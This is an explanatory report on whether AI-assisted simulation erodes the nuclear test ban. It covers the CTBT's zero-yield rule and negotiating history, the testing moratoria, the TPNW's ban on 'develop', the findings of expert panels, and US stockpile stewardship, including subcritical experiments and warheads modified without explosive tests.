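# Whether AI-enhanced simulation weakens nuclear test bans

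## What does the nuclear test ban forbid, and what does it allow?

A nuclear test ban is a commitment by states not to set off nuclear explosions. The most important one, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but still has not entered into force thirty years later. Most of the states that used to test have stopped under moratoria, which are national promises that a government can drop when it chooses. The treaty and the moratoria together make up the test ban.

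An explosive test is one that sets off a nuclear explosion, however small. From 1945, weapons designers relied on such tests to develop new warheads. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna body preparing to implement the treaty, counts more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before the treaty and tests on only ten occasions since. Only North Korea has tested this century.

Supporters of the ban expected it to slow the development of new warheads, because designers have less reason to trust a design they cannot explode. But the ban still lets designers gain confidence in other ways, chiefly through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. If AI models can make simulation much faster, the exact boundary between forbidden and permitted work matters, and so do the negotiators' reasons for choosing it.

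### What counts as an explosion

Earlier agreements banned only some tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, but allowed underground explosions if the radioactive debris stayed inside the tester's borders. *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?* (Evans, 2020), a law article on what the test treaties cover, cites the scholar David Koplow's view that the 1963 treaty merely drove the explosions underground. A US-Soviet treaty of 1974 capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, several times the power of the first atomic bombs.

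The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size in any environment. Under Article I, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party gives up test explosions of nuclear weapons and "any other nuclear explosion", and must stop anyone else from setting one off in places under its jurisdiction or control. A second paragraph forbids causing, encouraging or taking part in anyone else's nuclear explosion. The words "any other" mean the ban also covers supposedly peaceful blasts, for which China had sought an exception.

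Article I does not define an explosion or give a figure for yield, the energy an explosion releases. The working definition comes from an interpretation shared by the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the only nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this interpretation, known as zero yield, the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release enough neutrons to keep splitting more. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, described it as the common understanding of all five states in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

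The treaty forbids hydronuclear tests because they reach a self-sustaining chain reaction, even though their yield is tiny. Subcritical experiments use nuclear material without reaching such a reaction, so the treaty allows them. The United States has conducted subcritical experiments in Nevada since 1997 to study how plutonium behaves under the pressure of chemical explosives. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for US legislators, had counted 28 of them by 2016 and gives the official justification that they cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia has reportedly held similar experiments since 1998.

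The rule is clear, but outsiders have trouble checking compliance. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, while its monitoring network can identify those of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to a statement by the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, quoted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on testing*. The United States has accused Russia and China of testing below that threshold, which both deny. The Arms Control Association's December 2025 policy paper, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, proposes radiation monitoring at the old test sites so that states could show that their experiments were subcritical. A former head of the US nuclear weapons agency suggested the same approach in 2023.

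### The bargain of 1994 to 1996

None of the Western nuclear powers initially proposed a zero-yield ban. Negotiations began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. For the first eighteen months, the United States wanted an exception for hydronuclear tests and France wanted a higher limit still, an official recalled at a briefing on 11 August 1995 (White House, 1995). The day before the briefing, France had signalled that it too might accept zero yield. The official added that the United States would keep helping France use the technical options emerging from the US non-explosive programme.

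Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, committed the United States to a zero-yield test ban. He could do so because the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories had assured him that the arsenal could be maintained without explosive tests. The substitute for those tests was stockpile stewardship, the programme that keeps US warheads certified through simulation, experiments, inspection and old test data. Certification is the laboratories' formal judgement that a warhead will work as required. The zero-yield treaty and a large programme of simulation and experiment were therefore part of one package. *The Status of Negotiations*, a document in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive, sets out a US negotiating position that includes both a true zero and a treaty that must not prohibit work needed to keep the stockpile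 safe and reliable.

Clinton attached further conditions, which the administration called safeguards. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) lists stewardship first, including "a broad range of effective and continuing experimental programs", followed by modern laboratories able to attract and keep scientists. The International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, another official fact sheet, adds intelligence, monitoring and readiness to test again. The last safeguard, which Clinton thought no president would ever have to use, allowed for withdrawal from the treaty. If the secretaries of defense and energy reported that they could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a weapon type critical to the deterrent, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to invoke the treaty's "supreme national interests"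 clause and test.

American support for the ban has therefore depended from the start on how well other methods can replace nuclear tests. Better simulations weaken the case in Washington for withdrawing from the treaty.

Governments without nuclear weapons saw the same substitutes as a gap in the treaty. Indonesia proposed that the ban cover subcritical experiments but withdrew the idea "in the spirit of compromise and for the sake of consensus", as it explained in July 1997, after the US conducted a subcritical experiment that month. India wanted the ban to cover computer simulation, and the nuclear powers refused. Evans concludes that Article I allows both activities, because the ordinary sense of "explosion" excludes them, states tried and failed to add them, and nobody has protested much since. This reading is not seriously disputed. Evans calls the omission a loophole that lets the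 nuclear powers prolong and even improve their arsenals, but rejects as naive the view that it cancels the treaty's benefits.

France and China had meanwhile both announced that they needed a last round of tests to collect enough data to stop for good, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Those data became part of each country's test record, the information a state holds from its own past explosions. China's last declared test came in July 1996. Simulation was most useful to states that had such a record, and critics in Geneva complained that the treaty would freeze each nuclear power at the level it had reached.

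Article I also does not limit computing power or the kind of software a laboratory may run, so it permits newer methods as well as older ones. One newer method that recurs throughout the debate about AI and warheads is the surrogate model, a machine-learning model that scientists train on the results of a slow simulation to approximate those results quickly. Its answers depend on that simulation, so it still needs validation, which means checking a model's predictions against measurements of the real thing.

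### 188 signatures and no entry into force

The Geneva talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, chiefly because India objected. Australia took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The United States was among the 71 states that signed on the day the treaty opened for signature.

By July 2026 the CTBTO counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The newest party is Tonga, which signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. That many ratifications would be enough for most treaties, but this one can enter into force only when all 44 states on a 1996 list of countries with nuclear power or research reactors have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a requirement like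 this because they did not want to accept limits that aspiring nuclear powers could escape.

Nine states whose ratification is required for the treaty to enter into force have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. All but India, North Korea and Pakistan have signed it. Russia is the most recent addition, having withdrawn its ratification in November 2023 while remaining a signatory. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in October 1999, after a short debate that was largely about whether stockpile stewardship, then unproven, would work. The first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification.

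More than 90 per cent of the monitoring network's 337 facilities are already operating, and the network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. But on-site inspections, which would let an international team visit a suspicious place, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

Until the test ban enters into force, the law of treaties still requires states that have signed it to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. In September 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would do so. The duty does not bind the three states that never signed, and a signatory can end it by announcing that it will not become a party. It also lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed", and lawyers disagree about how that phrase applies after so many years.

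### The moratoria

In practice, most of the restraint on testing comes from moratoria, some of which are older than the treaty. A protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out most of its tests, pushed Moscow into a one-year halt to testing in October 1991. The US Congress responded by passing its own moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992, days after the last American test. Clinton extended it in July 1993, and it has held since. India declared a moratorium after its tests of May 1998. Pakistan, which tested weeks later, did the same and promised not to be the first in its region to resume testing.

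These promises have lasted surprisingly long, but they have no inspectors and no legal force. A declaration for the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025), the latest in a series of meetings to promote ratification, urged states to maintain the moratoria but stressed that they lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect". The moratoria are also under strain. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and President Putin then ordered officials to draft proposals for a possible Russian test. Neither country has carried out an explosive test since. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

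### A second treaty, with the word "develop"

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which entered into force on 22 January 2021. Under Article 1, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), parties undertake never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons. Unlike the 1996 treaty, the TPNW does not use the word "explosion" in its ban on testing, and it adds the word "develop". Lawyers have asked whether either change means that the treaty covers simulation and subcritical experiments.

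Commentators disagree about what "test" means in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The first draft, of May 2017, copied the CTBT's wording exactly, but the negotiators later replaced it with a broader phrase. Daniel Rietiker and Manfred Mohr infer that the new phrase covers subcritical and simulated tests, and Cuba's declaration on ratifying the treaty in 2018 adopts the same interpretation. But Ecuador and Brazil asked for an explicit ban on non-explosive testing and did not get one, and Sweden and Mexico wanted no testing clause at all because they feared it would undercut the CTBT. Stuart Casey-Maslen, who wrote a commentary on the treaty, regards the result as a compromise narrower than several delegations had wanted. Evans reviewed the drafting record and finds it hard to say with any certainty that "test" covers more than explosions. That caution seems right, since the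 delegations never agreed on the point.

The treaty's ban on developing nuclear weapons gives a firmer basis for prohibiting simulation and subcritical testing than its ban on testing does. Ireland argued during the negotiations that "develop" would cover computer simulation, and Casey-Maslen holds that it covers subcritical testing. Evans argues that it covers both, because each helps a state learn how its weapons perform and modify them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaty, now treats it as settled that "test" means detonation and that the ban on development covers all non-explosive testing.

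There is some doubt about whether the ban covers early research. In the parallel case of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the commentator Walter Krutzsch reads "develop" as covering only work at an advanced stage with a recognisable purpose. Casey-Maslen rejects any such threshold, and Austria told the 2017 conference that development includes research and design. On Krutzsch's view, the ban might not cover an exploratory simulation. Simulating an actual warhead to see whether it works would be much harder to defend.

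The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* does not bind the governments that run warhead simulations. It had 73 parties in early 2025, according to the United Nations' status page for the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined when the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). The United States, Britain and France declared when the treaty was adopted that they would never become parties and that their legal obligations would not change.

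## Why was the ban expected to restrain new warheads?

The negotiators declared in the treaty's preamble that ending nuclear explosions would serve disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and by "ending the development of advanced new types". The second expectation is stronger, because advanced new types should stop appearing, while existing weapons may keep improving more slowly.

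The treaty does not forbid designing warheads, so the expected restraint on new ones depends on how weapons laboratories and armed forces behave when they cannot test.

### From a missing test to a missing warhead

Without explosive testing, designers never see a new warhead work as a whole. They can measure parts of the process in experiments and calculate the rest on computers, but they cannot check the prediction for that particular design. This leaves design uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a warhead that has never been explosively tested will perform as predicted. Laboratory directors, who have to vouch for the weapon, then refuse to certify it. Armed forces will not base a war plan on an uncertified weapon, so the design is not built.

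Uncertainty about an untested warhead is a scientific matter, but the refusal to certify it reflects a standard that laboratories set for themselves, and the refusal to deploy it is a military and political choice. A government in a hurry could lower the standard and deploy the warhead anyway. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, allows for this, claiming that without explosive tests it is "more difficult, although not impossible" to field new warhead designs.

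The history of testing supports the first part of the argument. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that most US tests had served to develop new designs. The United States never conducted more than one test a year to check confidence in the stockpile, and almost all of those tests used newly built weapons. Nobody had seen a need to explode older warheads regularly to find out whether they still worked. Ending tests therefore hindered the design of new weapons far more than the maintenance of old ones.

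A single test was never enough to certify a warhead, though. George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, has said that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because there were never enough tests to cover the full range of conditions. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, quote the remark to argue that the laboratories' certification never depended on testing. The remark shows that certification always combined test results with calculation and judgement, but not that laboratories were willing to do without test results. Spaulding (2023), in *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, points out that every US design now deployed went through full-scale underground tests.

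It is harder to say how much the ban itself restrained new warheads, because its effect shows only when a government wants them, and for more than twenty years the United States did not. President George H. W. Bush announced a policy of developing no new designs in 1992, four years before the treaty. The founding strategy for stockpile stewardship stated in 1994 that "No new weapons are being designed". According to Prager and Córdova Carrizales, that outlook lasted until about 2018, when a Pentagon review of nuclear policy rejected a rigid rule against new capabilities.

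### What the expert panels found

Three scientific panels examined the question for US policymakers between 1995 and 2012. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on sensitive technical matters, finished *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall et al., 1995) days before Clinton committed the country to a zero-yield ban. The group concluded that fifty years of experience and more than 1,000 tests justified high confidence in the warheads the United States planned to keep, and that the country could accept a permanent ban so long as the treaty let it withdraw in an emergency.

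The panel explicitly assumed that the government would keep to Bush's policy of no new designs, so its reassurance covered only old warheads. Drell and colleagues warned the laboratories against altering even those, since a change meant as an improvement might make a weapon less reliable. They thought the laboratories might need a test to certify the repair if a grave fault ever destroyed confidence in an existing type. They also considered allowing small tests, but these would help in the long run only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the ban on tests into a limit on their size.

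In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences panel that included three former directors of the weapons laboratories responded to the objections that had led the Senate to reject the treaty three years earlier. The panel judged that the United States could maintain its existing warheads without tests, and that confidence in them was better justified than it had been in 1992. But it did not believe that stewardship would let the laboratories certify new designs unless the government accepted "a substantial reduction in the confidence" attached to certification or returned to earlier, simpler kinds of weapon.

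Critics had already raised the worry that powerful new computers and experimental machines would undermine the ban. The panel considered this and disagreed. It expected only designs with "a credible test pedigree" to enter the stockpile, whether or not the new facilities met their goals. This conclusion was meant to hold even if the computing programme succeeded completely. But the panel was judging the programme as it stood in 2002 and could not have examined the methods that followed.

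The National Research Council, the academies' research arm, updated the study ten years later. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the weapons a state could develop without testing depended on its past tests. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states could probably modify their warheads without testing if the changes stayed within "the design range of their test experience". Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic (long-range) weapon outside that range without several tests large enough for outsiders to detect. States without such test experience could have no confidence in an advanced modern weapon until they had tested it.

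The ban looks weaker for lesser weapons. According to the National Research Council, countries at different levels of skill could develop weapons for regional threats or battlefield use with or without the treaty. The committee also found that stewardship had advanced enough since 2002 for laboratories to consider reusing or replacing nuclear components, rather than mostly refurbishing them as before. So the range of permitted change grew within a decade, even though the committee still treated the test record as the outer limit. A limit based on past tests is bound to stretch somewhat, because better calculation lets a laboratory learn more from the same data.

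Not everybody accepted the 2012 findings. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* records a panel of three defence experts that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held eleven days after the study came out, because specialists still disagreed. The studies also describe foreign laboratories from an American point of view. The 2002 panel conceded that other countries might demand less confidence than the United States does, but added that most of them also had poorer technology.

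### The Hiroshima objection

The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 was of a type it had never tested, so a test ban can hardly keep a determined government from getting an atomic bomb. The 2012 committee likewise found that a country with no test experience and a modest industrial base could confidently deploy a simple weapon without testing, provided it had the nuclear material. Such a country might also manufacture a more advanced weapon without a test if another state gave it a proven design.

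Treaty supporters reply that the ban restrains the development of more advanced weapons. A newcomer may manage to build a heavy, crude weapon without testing, but the compact and far more powerful weapons that fit on long-range missiles require further steps that few governments would trust untested. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that how far a state could advance without testing "is not exactly clear". It adds that under the ban a newcomer cannot demonstrate a weapon with a test explosion, as India did in 1974, without a very high risk of detection.

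The reply is convincing about advanced weapons, but it limits what the ban can be expected to achieve. The difficulty of obtaining bomb material, and the inspections that track that material, do more than the test ban to stop a state from building its first weapon. The ban's technical constraint is on states that already have weapons and want better ones, and these states also have the best simulations.

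### What would survive better simulation

Three other effects of the ban depend little on design uncertainty. One is the political norm against testing, which most states have respected even without a treaty in force. Horschig's *Fragile Consensus?* (2025) counts six tests and at least eleven threats of testing in this century, and concludes that states now use tests and threats as much to exert pressure as to develop weapons. A government that tests faces diplomatic consequences however good its simulations are. Horschig argues that simulation may even have strengthened the norm by making tests look unnecessary after the Cold War.

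The ban also sends a signal to states without nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, partly because the nuclear powers promised a test ban. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a European Leadership Network working group, describes the test ban as a sign that the nuclear powers still take their duty to disarm seriously. Simulation could weaken this signal more easily than it could weaken the norm, because the nuclear powers could keep their promise not to test and still disappoint those who took it as a promise about new weapons.

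A long moratorium also erodes the ability to carry out underground tests, which takes a suitable site, special equipment and people who know how to use them. This makes a return to testing slower and more expensive, and simulation cannot restore what is lost. The National Research Council found that stewardship alone would not preserve some of these capabilities, so the government had to maintain them separately if it wanted to be able to test within two to three years, as a presidential directive required.

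These effects became more important in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting the number of US and Russian strategic weapons, expired. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* contrasts such limits on numbers with the moratorium on testing, which affects the quality of weapons. That contrast is valid only to the extent that the design-uncertainty argument is. If laboratories could certify advanced new types without tests, the moratorium would still prevent explosions and reassure other governments, but it would no longer do much to limit the quality of weapons.

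### Confidence against restraint

Clinton's reliance on stewardship was risky in the early years. Victor Reis, the official who designed the programme, told Physics Today in 1997 that it was working in "an area of significant unknowns". Each improvement in simulation since then has made the ban easier for the nuclear powers to accept, and so made them less likely to withdraw. It has also reduced the uncertainty that was supposed to restrain new designs, so the treaty may stay in force but do less to prevent them.

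Pifer (2024), a former American diplomat, argues in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that stewardship has answered the doubts that defeated ratification in 1999. He cites George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, who thought a senator might have been right to vote against the treaty then and right to vote for it later. Ratification would also lock in an American lead, because the United States carried out about half of all nuclear tests in history and, in Pifer's view, no other country has a programme to match stewardship.

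This argument depends on simulation being good enough for old warheads but not for advanced new ones. The 2002 panel took this position, which is coherent as long as simulation is reliable only for designs close to those already tested. Pifer's appeal to an American lead is less comfortable for anyone who values the ban as disarmament, because it implies that the treaty restrains other countries more than the United States.

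The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division of the wartime bomb project, wrote to Clinton in April 1997 that the purpose of ending tests was to prevent new nuclear weapons from emerging. In the letter, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997), he supported stewardship of existing warheads but opposed funding "computational experiments, or even creative thought" aimed at new categories of weapon. Clinton's safeguards required no such work, so the government could give it up without weakening the deterrent.

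Nearly thirty years later, Prager and Córdova Carrizales go further and call stewardship itself "a test-ban work-around". They would prefer a much reduced programme and no testing. They also warn that new concepts or major design changes could produce pressure inside the United States to test. This warning seems at odds with their main charge, because if stewardship gave the United States all the advantages of testing, a new design would create no such pressure. The two claims are consistent only if simulation can take a design much of the way but leave enough doubt for somebody to ask for a test explosion. That seems the likelier situation, and it may be the most dangerous one for the treaty.

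Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, supports ratification but shares some of the critics' unease. Spaulding argues that stewardship has worked so well that the laboratories "now feel emboldened" to use it for new designs as well as maintenance, and calls keeping the treaty while modernising the arsenal a form of diplomatic hypocrisy.

Some advocates of testing also rely on the uncertainty that the ban's drafters hoped to preserve. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia weapons laboratory and testified to the Senate about the treaty. Robinson warned that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while others tested below the level that monitors can detect, it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage". His argument holds only if explosions still provide information that computers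 cannot. Robinson agreed with the treaty's drafters that the ban restrains weapons work, but objected that it would restrain the United States rather than the countries that kept testing.

### Three questions for judging erosion

All sides can cite the same advances in simulation, so those advances alone do not show that the ban has weakened. Three questions about how states use them are more useful.

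The ban's restraint on new warheads would weaken if a laboratory certified a novel design without a nuclear test. A novel design here is one outside the range of the state's own test record, because the 2012 committee already expected changes within that range. A laboratory might certify such a design because its predictions had become good enough, or because it had quietly accepted more doubt than before. Only the first would be an effect of simulation. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell which had happened, because weapons laboratories do not publish the evidence behind their certifications.

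A laboratory's approval of an untested warhead does not guarantee that the military will deploy it. In the United States, the commander of the nuclear forces reports each year on the reliability of the weapons, as do the laboratory directors. Armed forces with plenty of tested warheads have little reason to accept one whose reliability is in doubt. A state with few alternatives, or one whose leaders can overrule the engineers, might be more willing to accept it.

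Prager and Córdova Carrizales find it inconceivable that an enemy would doubt the deadliness of thousands of American warheads, regardless of whether the laboratories had certified any one type. A new nuclear state with only a handful of weapons faces more scepticism, which is one reason to test openly. Spaulding interprets the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 largely as demonstrations, since both countries stopped after a few tests.

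States may also overestimate what simulation can do. A 1994 JASON report, separate from the 1995 study of testing, warned that other nations might see stewardship as an attempt to keep developing more sophisticated weapons. A government that thinks its rival can perfect new warheads on a computer may build up its own forces in response, even if the rival's laboratories would never certify such a design. Ajudeonu and colleagues suggest that advanced simulation supported by AI could also encourage would-be nuclear states to put too much faith in their own simulations and think they can skip testing.

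## What new warheads have been fielded without explosive tests?

The last full-scale American test was on 23 September 1992, according to the Nevada National Security Site. Since then the United States has given modified warheads new military roles without testing them. It is also developing a submarine warhead that it calls its first new programme in nearly four decades. France has fielded several warheads since its last test in January 1996, and Britain is working on a replacement for its only type. If simulation has weakened the restraint that the ban's supporters expected, the evidence should appear in these warheads.

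### What took the place of explosive tests

Stockpile stewardship begins with the record of past tests, the last of which was thirty-four years ago. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories, keeps this data, much of it still on paper, film and microfiche. The department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request for the year that began in October 2026, sets out the NNSA's plans to digitise the records faster, partly with AI tools.

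Computer codes turn that record into predictions about warheads as they age or as engineers change them. The most powerful machine for this work, the El Capitan supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, can perform up to 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, described such modelling as "essential for designing and certifying the nuclear stockpile". The word "designing" is a change from 1994, when the founders of stewardship wrote that they were designing no new weapons.

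Scientists also need new measurements to compare with the codes. Some come from large laboratory machines such as the National Ignition Facility, a laser complex at Livermore that reproduces some conditions of a nuclear explosion on a tiny scale. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that many of NNSA's scientific facilities are decades old.

Every year the laboratories use all of this to assess each type of warhead, and the results go to the president and Congress. The laboratory directors must also say whether they need an explosive test to settle a problem. No director has publicly asked for one.

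The budget for this work is growing quickly, though simulation accounts for little of the growth. The table compares Congress's 2026 appropriations with NNSA's 2027 request, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons work | 20,378 | 27,441 | +35% |
| Modernising production | 5,327 | 8,786 | +65% |
| Research, technology and engineering | 3,310 | 4,567 | +38% |
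| – simulation and computing | 866 | 910 | +5% |
| – assessment science, including subcritical experiments | 976 | 1,504 | +54% |
| – laser and other fusion experiments | 829 | 914 | +10% |
| – rapid and advanced capabilities | 145 | 499 | +244% |

The 2026 figures exclude a one-off $3.9 billion, including $115 million for AI, that Congress had already granted in a 2025 law. The request is also not certain to pass. House appropriators proposed giving the agency 17 per cent less than it requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

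Simulation makes up about 3 per cent of the weapons budget request. Nearly half of the new money would go to modernising production, including the factories that make plutonium cores and other parts. This suggests that the United States now finds it harder to build warheads than to calculate how they behave. Williams told Congress that NNSA "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on production. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), a trade newsletter, pointed out that the request contains no line for explosive tests.

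### Subcritical experiments

Subcritical experiments help the laboratories find out whether ageing, new materials or new manufacturing methods affect the plutonium in a warhead. The Department of Energy calls them the most direct link between its laboratory physics and the old explosive tests. They also maintain the skills of a generation of scientists who have never taken part in an explosive test.

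The pace of this work has varied. An experiment called Pollux in December 2012 was the 27th, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted an official statement that 33 experiments had preceded the one of 14 May 2024, making it the 34th. The laboratories carried out 27 in the first fifteen years and only seven in the next eleven. The W76-2, discussed below, entered service during the slower period, and its certification probably relied much more on old tests and simulation than on new experiments with plutonium.

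NNSA wants to speed up its subcritical experiments again. NNSA (2024) presented the May 2024 experiment as the first in a series, and Cooper (2024) reported in *NNSA Concludes 1st Subcritical Experiment in Nimble Series at PULSE Facility* that the agency planned to hold them more often. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the other main design laboratory, expected to start a series of five in early 2026, which its test director had been preparing since 2018. But the Department of Energy says it postponed several 2026 campaigns, and its 2027 request covers work on four. The total may therefore not have risen far above 34.

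The laboratories are also building two new underground test beds in Nevada. The 2027 request includes $154 million for the first, $92 million for the second and $50 million for a new entrance to the underground laboratory, a total of about $296 million. None of the three projects received construction money in the regular 2026 budget, though the 2025 law supplied $53 million for the first test bed. The department expects to finish that test bed in November 2029 and estimates that the second will be delayed by nine to twelve months. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise less than NNSA requested for assessment science, the programme that pays for both test beds.

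Officials have widened their reasons for the upgrade. In early 2024 Thomas Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told reporters he did not think the late arrival of one of the new instruments would delay the W93, the planned submarine warhead, because the instrument had "more to do with the legacy stockpile" (Exchange Monitor, 2024). In its 2027 request, the department says the new facilities are to "enable design certification of nuclear systems" and lists the W93 among the warheads they will support.

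The energy secretary, Chris Wright, was blunter in November 2025, when he explained President Trump's announcement that the United States would resume testing. Wright said the tests would stop short of a nuclear explosion and would involve "new systems", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). None of this breaches the zero-yield rule, but it weakens the earlier assurance that subcritical experiments are for maintaining old warheads.

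Other nuclear powers do similar work, though they publish less about it. Russia acknowledged a series of subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, in late 1998. Britain took part in two of the American experiments in Nevada, in 2002 and 2006. It also shares a laboratory at Valduc in eastern France with the French weapons programme under a 2010 treaty, and both governments regard the experiments there as consistent with the test ban. China's programme is the hardest to judge. Analysts have seen new tunnels and shafts in satellite images of its test site at Lop Nur, but these could be for subcritical experiments or to prepare for an explosive test.

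### The warhead that Congress cancelled

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious American attempt after 1992 to replace old warheads rather than refurbish them. Congress first funded it in the 2005 budget. Supporters argued that the laboratories had designed the Cold War warheads with little room for error, and that each repair would move the warheads slightly further from the tested versions. They said a replacement that was easier to manufacture and certify would make a return to testing less likely.

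Officials avoided calling the Reliable Replacement Warhead a new weapon because it would do the same military job as the warhead it replaced. Critics replied that any warhead with new nuclear components was new. Two laboratory teams competed to design it, and in March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design, largely because it was more closely tied to past tests, which gave the agency more confidence that it could certify the warhead without another test.

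Even so, JASON, the scientific advisory group that had endorsed a test ban in 1995, reviewed the plans in 2007 and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress refused further development money that December, and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2009. Legislators questioned its cost and purpose as well as its certification, so the cancellation does not prove that the test ban stopped it. But the choice of Livermore's design does show the ban's influence, because the government preferred the candidate with the stronger test record.

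### Old designs with new jobs

The W76-2 is a low-yield version of the W76, the most numerous American submarine warhead. The Pentagon called for it in a February 2018 policy review. The first one left the production line a year later, and the Pentagon confirmed its deployment in February 2020. Officials described it as a modification of an existing warhead that the United States had tested before 1992. Its new military purpose was to give the president a smaller nuclear option on a ballistic missile that would be hard to intercept. Opponents in Congress objected that an enemy could not tell such a missile from one carrying full-strength warheads.

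The B61-13 bomb was produced even faster. The government announced it in October 2023 and completed the first one in May 2025, almost a year early. NNSA approved the last of a set of its nuclear components on 1 September 2026, after less than two years of production, and has been delivering finished bombs to the air force (NNSA, 2026). The bomb has the safety, security and accuracy features of its predecessor, the B61-12, but a yield meant for harder targets and larger areas. It replaces some of the older B61-7s. The Department of Energy calls it a "modern variant" of the B61, a family that has been in service longer than any other American nuclear weapon.

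The W76-2 and the B61-13 both let commanders do things they could not do before with the same delivery system. In a military sense, that makes them qualitative improvements of the kind the treaty was meant to constrain, according to its preamble. Neither needed a breakthrough in simulation. As the 2012 National Research Council panel predicted, a state that has already tested a family of warheads can adapt one of them to a new purpose.

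### The W87-1 and the W93

The W87-1 will replace the W78, one of the oldest American warheads, and will be carried by Sentinel, the air force's next land-based missile. The Department of Energy describes it as a modified design of the W87-0, which is already in service, and says it will be more secure. Development engineering began in 2023. The programme would receive $913 million in 2027 and is due to produce its first warhead in 2033.

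The warhead needs newly made plutonium cores, or pits, because the United States cannot simply take them from older weapons as it did for most refurbishments. *The W93 Warhead and Other Future New-Design Nuclear Weapons* (2022), a paper by the New Mexico campaign group NukeWatch, argues that future pits will probably depart substantially from tested designs. Since the moratorium rules out a full test, the group fears that the changes could erode confidence in the weapons or push the country back into testing. The group cites experts who estimate that existing pits last a century or more, and the government already stores more than 15,000 of them.

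NukeWatch's argument depends on the size of the departures, which is classified. But its warning about incentives is fair. A laboratory that changes a warhead creates uncertainty that it then has to remove, and some of the money for subcritical experiments goes towards studying the effects of those changes.

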